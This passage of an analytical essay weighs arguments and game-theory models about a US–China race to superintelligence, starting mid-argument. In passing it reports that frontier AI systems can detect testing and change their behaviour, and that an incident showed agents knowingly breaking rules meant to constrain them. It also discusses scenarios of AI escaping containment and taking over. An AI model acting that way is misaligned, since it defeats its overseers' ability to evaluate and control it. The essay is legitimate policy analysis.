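Aschenbrenner's reply is that he would offer China the deal early enough to head off a desperate attack. Harris and Harris add that private companies approaching superintelligence would provoke China just as much as a government project would. That is a fair defence of government involvement, but it doesn't make trying to win any safer. The deal would require China to trust a country that was about to become strong enough to break its promises. A longer lead might not help either. It would give America more time for safety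 work, but also give China more time to see that it was losing and respond.

### Who would be in charge

Even a project that avoided war and kept control of its AI could end badly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists authoritarian lock-in among the main risks from advanced AI, along with loss of control, misuse and war between great powers. A national project would give a small group control of the technology, partly because good security requires a small group. Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a burst of AI-driven progress would bring many decisions that are hard to reverse, so there might be little time to correct a mistake.

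Aschenbrenner answers that somebody will have this power, and that an elected government is a better choice than a company's chief executive. He argues that the American military could already seize control of the country, but laws, courts and custom have kept it from doing so. He would also have the Senate confirm the project's leading officials, and he thinks allies would provide a further check.

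This is a persuasive argument against leaving superintelligence to companies, but a weaker reason to trust the project, because one of the safeguards Aschenbrenner mentions is that generals refuse illegal orders. Like Amodei, he expects robot armies to remove that limit on dictators, and they would remove it for an American president too. The Quebec Agreement also gives little reason to trust allies as a check, since Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946. Harris and Harris would start with procedures borrowed from nuclear weapons, such as independent approval of major decisions, and would forbid anyone from using the most persuasive models alone. They want these rules in place before the project has anything dangerous.

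### Does talk of a race create one?

*Against Aschenbrenner* also objects to how Aschenbrenner describes the problem. Deogin uses the idea of securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that people will accept extraordinary measures. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied ten plausible threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. He concluded that great powers tended to fail when each focused on protecting itself and neglected the common danger. Deogin counts 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity", and argues that Aschenbrenner is helping to cause the race he claims to predict.

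The criticism matters most once America is ahead, because Aschenbrenner assumes that the project would then use its lead to slow down. But the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed, and during the Cold War Americans worried about a "missile gap" that did not exist. Officials who have spent years telling the country that its survival depends on winning may not feel safe enough to stop, even with a two-year lead.

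Defenders of the plan can reply that explaining why cooperation has failed does not show that it would work with China. Sears counts a case as a failure when governments do not deal adequately with the danger, so failure goes with bad outcomes partly by definition. Deogin treats the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons as a partial success for thinking about humanity as a whole, while Aschenbrenner credits American power. Both probably contributed. On whether there is enough time for an agreement, Deogin's examples include the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which took only about a year to draft and negotiate. But the plan failed, partly because America already had the bomb and the Soviet Union would not stop developing one until America gave it up.

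### How the political forecasts have fared

Early critics focused on Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts. Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the prediction of AGI by 2027 depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner's forecasts about AI have done well so far. He expected agents to begin automating software engineering widely by 2027 or 2028, and AI already writes most of the code at leading companies. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) scores him as a forecaster before turning to his politics. His technical and political predictions need separate scores because much less of what he predicted about governments has happened.

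| Forecast | Expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington asks whether it needs a Manhattan Project for AGI | 2026–27 | Happened early |
| China launches a formidable AGI effort | Before the American project | Large investments, but its aims are in dispute |
| Leading American companies merge their efforts | By about 2028 | Has not happened |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | By about 2028 | Has not happened |
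| Democracies form a coalition to build superintelligence | By about 2028 | Has not happened |
| A government project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | Has not happened |

The first forecast came true within months. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. The White House's AI Action Plan, launched in July 2025, described a race for "global dominance". The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reported progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations.

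But federal support for an industry is not the project Aschenbrenner had in mind. Private investors still pay for most of the computing, and the companies still compete despite their voluntary commitments to the White House. He also expected Washington to become sombre and afraid around 2026 or 2027, but the White House has sounded more cheerful. A presidential letter in its science policy report, *A New Golden Age* (2026), lists the Manhattan Project alongside the Apollo programme among the achievements that powered the American century.

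He gave the project itself until 2028 to appear, so he could still be right. But no single project yet exists that could give up some of America's lead to work on safety.

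## The argument that the race is lost whoever wins

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both plan for a winner that controls the AI it builds. Tegmark replied in *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024 that no winner would have that control, and that the contest is therefore a suicide race rather than an arms race.

### Tegmark's premises

The argument has four steps:

1. If the race goes on, somebody will soon build AI that matches people at essentially all mental work, and superintelligence will follow.
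2. Nobody will have worked out how to align or control it by then.
3. A superintelligence that nobody controls would overthrow the government that built it as surely as that government's rivals.
4. So racing is against the interests of every country in the race.

Tegmark says his argument requires only that the AI arrive before the means of controlling it, so the exact date is irrelevant. He also thinks the race makes this order more likely, because if the West scales quickly, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

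The people Tegmark is arguing with mostly accept the third premise. He points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree AI could take over and only predict that they will not lose control of it. So the argument depends mainly on the second premise. His evidence for it is that companies have mostly trained models not to say bad things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first human-level system to combine a language model with memory, programming tools and other software, and he thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun. He was right about the design, since developers now build their agents this way.

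He challenged his critics to publish a plan for aligning one of these systems, and several readers tried. One suggested training a model on large artificial datasets that illustrate human values, before the model became clever enough to fool its evaluators. Another proposed making an agent check the likely results of any major action against a written set of principles. The same reader wanted the agent to follow instructions above all, so that people could keep correcting it.

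Tegmark objected that the first plan contained no proofs and no numerical limit on the risk. Regulators expect a jet engine to have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour, and he thought it would be crazy to launch AGI without a comparable guarantee, especially since AGI might look for weaknesses in its own restraints. His critics answered that nobody can write a proof covering everything a general AI might do in the world, so safety has to come from several imperfect layers of protection.

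Tegmark has the stronger factual case, because no developer can offer such a guarantee today. Without one, whoever builds the AI is taking a risk of unknown size, though the AI won't necessarily escape. Tegmark's conclusion therefore depends on how much risk a country should accept.

### Tools instead of superintelligence

Tegmark proposes going "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. He thinks it could deliver almost everything people hope for from AI, including new medicines, safer cars and cleaner energy.

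Each country would set safety standards for AI as it does for drugs and aircraft. Low-risk tools would face few rules or none. Before releasing a dangerous one, a company would have to give regulators quantitative evidence that it was safe. AGI would fail this test because nobody knows how to control it, so companies could not release it. For the most dangerous technologies, such as work on viruses that could start a pandemic, standards already cover development as well as sale, and Tegmark would treat AGI the same way. Companies would have a reason to research how to control AGI, because one that succeeded could make a fortune.

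Tegmark expects the United States and China to adopt these standards separately, without needing a treaty first, because neither government gains by letting one of its own companies build something that could overthrow it. The two countries would then share an interest in making other countries follow. He thinks waiting another couple of decades for AGI would be worth it, if necessary.

Readers objected to the word "tool". Most people take it to mean a system that does only what it is directly asked, but Tegmark's definition includes autonomous agents as long as people can control them. One reader complained that this reduces the plan to building AI safely, with too little detail to act on. A program that predicts protein shapes is clearly a tool, but a general assistant is harder to classify because a single question might lead it to write catastrophic code. Tegmark agreed that reasonable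 standards would ban completely unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones.

The ban would also be more disruptive now than in 2024. Companies now rely on general-purpose agents, and it is hard to see how any of these agents could pass a test that requires a numerical guarantee of control. A government that adopted Tegmark's standard today would have to withdraw these products or write an exception large enough to let much of the race continue.

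The standards would also become harder to enforce as dangerous AI came to need less compute. One reader expected that governments would eventually have to confiscate powerful home computers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing, as Tegmark does, but predicts that superintelligence will eventually need only widely available hardware. If so, Tegmark's plan would give alignment researchers more time, but it would still depend on their eventually succeeding.

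### If anyone builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth, whichever company or country built it. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

One reason is that training can leave a system with a goal its makers did not intend, as the coin experiment showed. Rendall and colleagues, who cite the book on this point, add that a superintelligence would not need to hate people to harm them. It might use up resources that people need. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with the builders of a hydroelectric project, who have nothing against ants but will flood an anthill that is in the way.

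If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a two-year lead helps only if the leader doesn't use it to build superintelligence. Nor would it be enough for the US to stop alone, because Americans would still die if China built it. This is why MIRI has drafted an international agreement to halt development, and why Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

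Few opponents of racing are so certain. Rendall and colleagues say that none of these outcomes is inevitable. They quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. They still oppose racing, because they think it would be foolish to ignore a danger this large even if it will probably never happen.

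### The Manhattan trap

National security officials may not want to take sides on how hard alignment is, and the argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) doesn't require them to. Katzke and Futerman accept the two assumptions behind the case for racing and examine what else follows from them. The assumptions are that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean and care most about their own survival.

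Superintelligence could overpower a nuclear-armed country only if its abilities grew suddenly. If they grew gradually, rivals could keep up or attack the project before it was finished. But people are also most likely to lose control during a sudden leap, because methods that worked on weaker systems may stop working and there would be no time to invent new ones. Losing control would also do the most damage in this case, since a system that could defeat any army could defeat its owner's.

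The assumption about governments also implies a risk of attack. As Deogin argued against Aschenbrenner, a rival that understood superintelligence would have reason to strike first, and America could hardly hide so large a project. Katzke and Futerman think the rival might try a limited attack, hoping to avoid nuclear war. It might hold back if it thought it could still win the race, but that would mean the race was close and neither side had time to spare for safety.

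Better security can stop a rival from keeping up by stealing the work, but it gives the rival more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman think winning could also concentrate enough power in a few hands to destroy the democracy the project set out to defend.

The prediction of war is the weakest part of the argument. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, especially while most leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they think an attack would become much more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

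The point about control is better, but it describes only a tendency, because alignment methods might happen to work on much stronger systems, even after a sudden leap. The point also applies more to the sudden leap that Aschenbrenner expects than to Amodei's plan, in which chip controls let the democracies pull ahead over several years. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a country could win gradually, because the losers would see what was happening and because technology spreads across borders. Amodei has an answer to the second objection, since chip controls are meant to slow that spread, but China would still see what was happening.

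### Why this is not a prisoner's dilemma

People who think an agreement is hopeless often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither did. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, gives an example. Suppose a country loses 1 point by building nuclear weapons, but can take 2 points from its rival if it gets them first. If the rival doesn't build, a country that builds gains 1 point instead of 0. If the rival does build, building reduces the country's loss from 2 points to 1. So both build, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

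Katzke and Futerman say that superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race only if the other races. The table shows one country's score in each game, including the game that results if any superintelligence kills everyone. Scores can be compared only within a column.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Any superintelligence kills everyone |
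|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country builds | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Only this country builds | 1 | 2 | Disaster |
| Only the rival builds | −2 | 0 | Disaster |
| Both build | −1 | 1 | Disaster |

In the trust dilemma, a country that expects its rival to hold back gets 10 by doing the same and 2 by cheating. If it expects the rival to race, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and which one they get depends on what each country expects of the other. In the last column, a country can never gain by building, so it would hold back even without a promise from its rival.

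Which game the countries are playing depends on how they rate the danger. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from racing ahead is larger than the shared risk, and a coordination game if the risk is larger. By the calculation in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to make it a coordination game if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good.

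The post also finds that the fear of losing to China, the usual reason for racing, has no effect on which of these two games the race is. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country is tempted to race by what it could gain while its rival holds back, and it can't lose to a rival that is holding back. Fear of losing still matters, because the worse defeat would be, the surer a country has to be that its rival has really stopped before it holds back too.

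That is why Katzke and Futerman care more about verification than punishment. Inspectors would mainly reassure two governments that already wanted to stop. They could miss some things, because a shared halt is so much better for each side than a shared race that both could tolerate some doubt. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the fear of war might be the only enforcement an agreement needed.

This is too optimistic if one of the governments thinks the risk is small, because that government would have a reason to cheat. Katzke and Futerman also expect that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI. That was easier to believe in 2024. Companies now pursue much stronger AI with the same chips and methods they use for their commercial models, so a datacentre might look much the same whether its owner was keeping or breaking the agreement.

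### Studying it in a closed laboratory

One reply to Tegmark describes a developer who accepts that releasing AGI would be suicidal but still wants to build it first. The developer would keep the system in a contained laboratory, measure how dangerous it was, test methods of control and release nothing until one worked. The results would also help governments decide what to demand of their rivals. Warnings about the danger could make this developer race harder, because a more dangerous system is more important to study before someone else has it. The developer would have a reason to stop only if there were evidence that the system would escape from the laboratory.

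This is a serious objection, because Tegmark's argument is mostly about what happens after someone loses control. As a precaution, one reader suggested slowing the system down and adding noise to its workings, then relaxing these limits gradually as testing went on. But the same reader expected dangerous abilities to appear suddenly, perhaps only months after AI learned to improve itself without help, and doubted that companies would tighten security before something went wrong. The first escape could leave no chance to tighten it afterwards. Another reader pictured the decision as an argument between a company's head and a few worried engineers. If enough companies have that argument, one will eventually make the wrong decision.

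Laboratory tests are also less informative than they sound. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour. They also cite reports on a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. And a rival's spies might steal the system and release it without running the tests.

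Containment may still be possible, and it would be more believable if the developer had plenty of time. In a close race, the developer would feel pressure to finish the tests early. Tegmark's standards would rule out this approach anyway, because they would forbid developing potentially uncontrollable AGI as well as releasing it.

### If the other side is not afraid

Tegmark thinks a government needs only to understand its own interests, because neither Washington nor the Chinese Communist Party wants to lose power to a machine. Several readers objected that a government might accept some risk of losing control if the alternative was domination by its rival, and that it could impose strict standards on consumer products while its military secretly built AGI.

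Katzke and Futerman give an example of how this could happen. Suppose America thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If America considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will build. One of Tegmark's readers took the reasoning further, arguing that if China is certain to go ahead, America might sensibly race even when an AI takeover is very likely, because it prefers a small chance of American control to the same small chance of Chinese control.

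These calculations leave out the effect of racing on the odds. If America races, China has a reason to hurry and there is less time for alignment, which can raise both the chance of losing control and the chance that China builds advanced AI. The calculations also depend on how much worse extinction is than defeat. When physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk. But during the Cold War some people said "Better dead than Red". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials in an AI race might think the same way.

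Some of the disagreement about tyranny is really about control. One reader suspected that Amodei puts the chance of permanent authoritarian rule well above the chance of extinction. Another pointed out that a dictator can rule through AI only if somebody controls the AI, so

P(permanent dictatorship) = P(people keep control) × P(dictatorship, if they keep control).

Suppose two people both think that whoever controls superintelligence has a 60% chance of becoming a permanent dictator. If one thinks people are 90% likely to keep control and the other thinks 10%, they would put the overall chance of such a dictatorship at 54% and 6% respectively. They could agree entirely about the Chinese government and still disagree about whether dictatorship or loss of control is the larger danger.

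Tegmark replied that even someone who fears dictatorship far more than extinction should not build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. America and China could both keep improving tools they can control, and nuclear weapons would continue to deter each from attacking the other. He thinks leaders have not grasped this because of a well-funded disinformation campaign, which he compares to those for tobacco and leaded petrol. China's leaders seem to him more worried than Western ones, though a reader called his evidence fairly weak.

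He may be right about what well-informed governments would do, but this doesn't explain how they would come to agree on the danger when AI experts still disagree. The leading country and the one behind it might also see the danger differently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a situation in which the country that is ahead pauses and the country behind uses the pause to overtake it. Even two frightened governments could race if each thought the other was not frightened. In every game that Abraham and colleagues analysed, a country that expects its rival to speed up will want to speed up too.

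### What would change an advocate's mind

A reader asked Tegmark when he would give up on cooperation and support the entente strategy. The reader imagined that China's leaders were determined to build AGI as fast as possible, with much worse safety plans than America's. America could then try to build it first or hope that China would change course. Tegmark answered that each country would stop out of self-interest, but he did not say what he would do if China didn't stop.

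His premises suggest that if nobody can control AGI, China's recklessness is no reason for America to build it too. To change his mind, he would need evidence about the technology, such as a numerical demonstration that its builder could keep control.

Katzke and Futerman should be easier to persuade to support racing. In their game, a country does better by racing if its rival is already racing, so proof of a secret Chinese project would weaken their case for restraint, although every danger they describe would remain. Yudkowsky and Soares could not support racing while they believed any superintelligence would kill everyone. The same proof would give them more reason to stop the Chinese project by force than to start an American one.

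The reader who asked the question thought the entente strategy might become necessary if China clearly refused to cooperate, but did not think the evidence showed a clear refusal yet. The reader warned that many people would have strong incentives to say it did.

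## How alignment difficulty and the size of the lead decide the question

A country that races gets only as much time for alignment as its lead allows. Relying on an agreement would give it much more time if the agreement held, but it could lose everything if the agreement failed. To choose, a government has to estimate how long alignment takes, how large its lead is and how likely an agreement is to hold. A small model with illustrative numbers can show how these estimates combine.

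### A model of the choice

Suppose researchers are equally likely to solve alignment in each month they work on it, and that it takes them T years on average. Their chance of solving it within t years is then

S(t) = 1 − exp(−t/T).

If T is five years, they have an 18% chance of succeeding within one year and an 86% chance within ten.

Now suppose the leading country has a lead of L years. If it races, it spends the whole lead on alignment before building superintelligence, and succeeds with probability S(L). If it makes a deal with its rival and the deal holds, it gets D more years and succeeds with probability S(L + D). If the deal fails, the outcome is worth nothing. The deal is therefore the better choice when

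chance that the deal holds > S(L) / S(L + D).

The table gives this threshold for a deal that adds ten years.

| Lead | Average time to solve alignment | Racing succeeds | A deal that holds succeeds | Deal is better if its chance of holding is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 86% | Almost 100% | 86% |
| 1 year | 5 years | 18% | 89% | 20% |
| 1 year | 20 years | 5% | 42% | 12% |
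| 3 months | 6 months | 39% | Almost 100% | 39% |
| 3 months | 5 years | 5% | 87% | 6% |
| 3 months | 20 years | 1% | 40% | 3% |

If alignment takes about six months, a country with a one-year lead will probably solve it without a deal. A deal could add at most 14 percentage points to its chances, so the country should accept only a very reliable one. If alignment takes five years, racing fails more than four times out of five, and even a deal that will probably collapse can be better than racing. If the lead is only three months, even someone who thinks alignment is easy should prefer a deal with a 50% chance of holding.

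The threshold never falls to zero, because the deal also becomes nearly hopeless as alignment gets harder. If alignment takes 200 years on average, racing with a one-year lead succeeds about 0.5% of the time and a ten-year deal about 5%. That is why people as pessimistic as Yudkowsky want a halt without a fixed end date.

Most people are unsure how hard alignment is. Someone who gives each of the three difficulties in the table a one-in-three chance should prefer a deal to racing if the deal is at least 47% likely to hold when the lead is a year, or 20% when it is three months. The 47% threshold is much higher than the middle case's 20% because nearly four-fifths of racing's chance of success comes from the case in which alignment is easy. So someone can reasonably prefer racing to an unreliable deal even if they think alignment will probably take years.

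### Spending the lead

The model favors racing by assuming that the leader uses its entire lead for safety. A country that used only a quarter of a one-year lead for safety would be no better off than one with a three-month lead, so the lower half of the table would apply to it.

A proposal called the surgical pause would use nearly all of the lead. The leader keeps developing AI until it is about to build a dangerous system, then stops for slightly less time than its rival needs to catch up. If China were two years behind, America would stop for just under two years. Researchers would spend the pause studying the most advanced systems available, and America would still finish first. In theory, a single leading company could do this without anyone else's agreement.

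The leader may not know how far ahead it is or when AI is about to become dangerous. If its lead could be anything from six to 18 months, it can safely use only the first six. With T at five years, that reduces its chance of success from the 18% in the table to about 10%. Proponents accept that the leader should be cautious about both estimates, but caution leaves some of the lead unused.

### What happens when a deal fails

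The model is also harsh on deals, because it treats every failure as a total loss. If F is the chance of success after a deal fails, the deal is better when

chance that the deal holds > (S(L) − F) / (S(L + D) − F).

Suppose a country loses half of its one-year lead if a deal fails, and then races with what remains. The threshold falls from 86% to 63% if alignment takes six months on average, from 20% to 11% if it takes five years, and from 12% to 6% if it takes twenty.

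It also matters when a deal collapses. If it lasts three years and leaves America with no lead, researchers have still had three years to work on alignment. With T at five years, they would have succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 18% in a race with a one-year lead. The worst failure is one in which America stops and China secretly continues from the first day. Detecting cheating quickly may therefore matter more than guaranteeing that a deal lasts ten years. Negotiating is much less risky than relying on a bad deal, since a government can talk for as long as it likes and refuse to sign.

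Racing may also change the size of the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If the United States raced and China sped up in response, cutting a one-year American lead to three months, racing would succeed only as often as it does in the lower half of the table.

### What a Chinese success is worth

If China cheats, it might align its own superintelligence. Suppose it has the same chance of doing so as America would have had in the race, and America values that outcome at w, on a scale where extinction is 0 and a democratic success is 1. Then F is w × S(L). If w is one half, the thresholds for a one-year lead fall to 76%, 11% and 6%. If w is −1, meaning that permanent Chinese rule would be as much worse than extinction as a democratic success would be better, they rise to 93%, 34% and 21%.

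The model also favours deals by assuming that one that holds has full value, no matter who builds superintelligence when the ten years are over. Suppose instead that China has caught up by then and is as likely as America to finish first, and that a Chinese success is worth nothing. The original thresholds then double. A person who expects alignment to take five years would want a deal that is at least 41% likely to hold, while a person who expects it to take six months would prefer racing even to a deal that is certain to hold. People who want an agreement therefore need a plan for what happens when it ends, as well as a way of making it last.

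### What an extra year is worth

Researchers can learn only so much about future systems from present ones, and much early theorising about alignment had little to do with the systems that companies eventually built. If ten years of halted development were worth only one year of work at the frontier, the thresholds for a one-year lead would be 88%, 55% and 51%. In the two harder cases, this assumption affects the result more than anything else in the model. A halt might also create risks later, because chips would keep improving and developers could make a sudden jump when it ended.

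Time may also be worth more late in AI development because AI can do some of the research. If AI made alignment researchers ten times as productive, a problem that would have taken them five years would take six months. A country with a one-year lead would then move from the second row of the table to the first, and its chance of winning the race safely would rise from 18% to 86%. Aschenbrenner's hopes for automated alignment research depend on such a speedup. But a deal could also begin late and let researchers keep using their best systems. The years gained that way would be worth much more than years of a halt that began today.

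### Why rivals cut corners

In practice, a leader deciding how much of its lead to give up has to consider what its rivals will do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this decision as a game between teams trying to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

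Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. If every team knows every other team's capability, the result depends on the gap between the top two, written Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second team can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then roughly what the second team can expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses

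safety = Δ / e,

or complete safety if the gap is larger than e. With a gap of 0.3, the leader's AI works only 30% of the time if enmity is 1, and 60% of the time if enmity is 0.5.

Both camps can use this result. A bigger lead makes the winner safer, as Amodei and Aschenbrenner expect. But halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead, and a government that says its rival's victory would be as bad as extinction is choosing the most dangerous level of enmity.

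When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety. Cutting it by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But if there are n teams, the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added x to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

safety = μ / (e × n),

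up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher μ increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
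| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut corners. But when enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

The five-team race is relevant because American companies compete with one another as well as with China. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge, which is also part of the case for a single national project. But in their game, any team can have complete safety if it gives up enough speed. If Tegmark is right that no developer can do that today, the teams' choices of safety level s make no difference.

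### Luck and decisiveness

The team with the highest score always wins in that game, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. They add a quantity called decisiveness, which controls how much a small advantage matters. A country whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 98% of the time when it is 20.

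More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change the result. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium it would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and success looked achievable. The United States spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test despite its physicists' lingering fear that it could ignite the atmosphere.

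This is awkward for people who say a lead of a few months could decide the future. If both governments believe them, both have a very strong reason to neglect safety. The belief would create this danger even if Bauschard is right that a small lead in models wouldn't decide much.

Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. When countries can see each other's capabilities, they may relax if they find they are far apart, or abandon caution if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness makes the race safer overall unless the race is highly decisive and enmity is high. Their example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so America built missiles quickly to catch up. When America learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 America had more than 1,000.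 By contrast, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik openly, and America, which was close behind, immediately hurried its own satellite programme. These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it, because the authors chose them to fit and the danger in the missile race was a build-up of weapons rather than a laboratory accident.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, perhaps by running a dangerous test before the winner finishes. Both sides then become less careful, because each gains less from its own caution when the other could still cause a disaster. A lead therefore offers limited protection, since America could be careful, win the race and still suffer from an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

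### When a bigger lead makes things worse

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger gap always makes the leader safer if everyone knows how large it is. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reached a less reassuring result in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which models two countries learning about a new technology. In each period, a country can use what it has or wait until it understands the technology better.

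If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is too weak to have much chance, the one behind waits, and the race is safer when one side leads than when they are tied. But if the rivals are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, it may gamble on a technology it barely understands, because waiting would probably mean losing. If it caught up, it could compete without taking such a large risk.

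So it matters how a country uses its lead. A coalition that kept China slightly behind and persuaded it that defeat would be permanent could create the most dangerous combination in the model. A much longer lead might make China give up, but the race would have to pass through the dangerous stage first. Lower enmity never increases the risk in the model, whatever the size of the gap.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support to the idea that being behind makes people reckless. Pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option gave faster progress and higher immediate rewards, but the player who chose it built up a private risk of disaster, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Fear of falling behind, an opponent's behaviour and a player's own early choices all contributed to unsafe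 play, so a taste for risk was not the whole explanation. Unlike the volunteers, governments have advisers and more time to think, and they would share the disaster with their rivals.

Stafford and colleagues also find that better safety knowledge can increase the risk. If a technology is so dangerous that neither country will use it, making it slightly safer may tempt both to use it. A large improvement still helps, because the added safety outweighs the temptation. Any improvement helps if the countries are already using their most dangerous systems, which is more likely when they are very hostile to each other. This supports sharing alignment methods with China if the race is already reckless, but argues against sharing partial methods if only fear of losing control is holding the two countries back.

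### When rivals slow down without being forced to

Rivals may sometimes slow down out of self-interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

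If both firms advance at full speed, their profits grow at some rate h. If both keep pace with safety, which advances at a fraction g of full speed, their profits grow at gh. Pacing together therefore lowers their growth by (1 − g) × h a year, and they gain if it avoids a risk larger than that. For example, if profits would grow at 50% a year in a race and safety advances at 80% of full speed, pacing lowers growth by 10 percentage points, so the firms would gain if racing exposed them to a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 10% a year.

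At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and firms can't sustain joint restraint. At intermediate risk, either racing or lasting joint restraint can be an equilibrium, as in the trust dilemma. Racing stops being an equilibrium only at high risk. Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier in this model because the firms give up less growth while waiting for it, whereas easier alignment favoured racing in this section's first model. The two results are compatible because they concern different decisions. If alignment is easy, a leader has less need of a rival's cooperation, but it also loses less from a short delay.

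In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, published in July, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examined the chance that a deal will hold. They considered two firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that learn only after a delay whether their rival has stopped. Each suspects that the other might be a type that never stops. With little trust, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

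Faster detection usually helps, but it can backfire at moderate levels of trust, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Very fast detection removes this problem. Armstrong and colleagues worried about a different kind of information, since a country may hurry if it knows a rival is close behind. Knowing that the rival has stopped gives the country a reason to stop too.

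The size of the lead also affects whether the two sides can agree. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a bargain in which the country behind gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, this works only if the lead is neither too small nor too large. The decisive lead that Aschenbrenner wants before offering terms could therefore be too large for such a bargain, although he would rely on military power as well as self-interest.

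### Plans for different amounts of time

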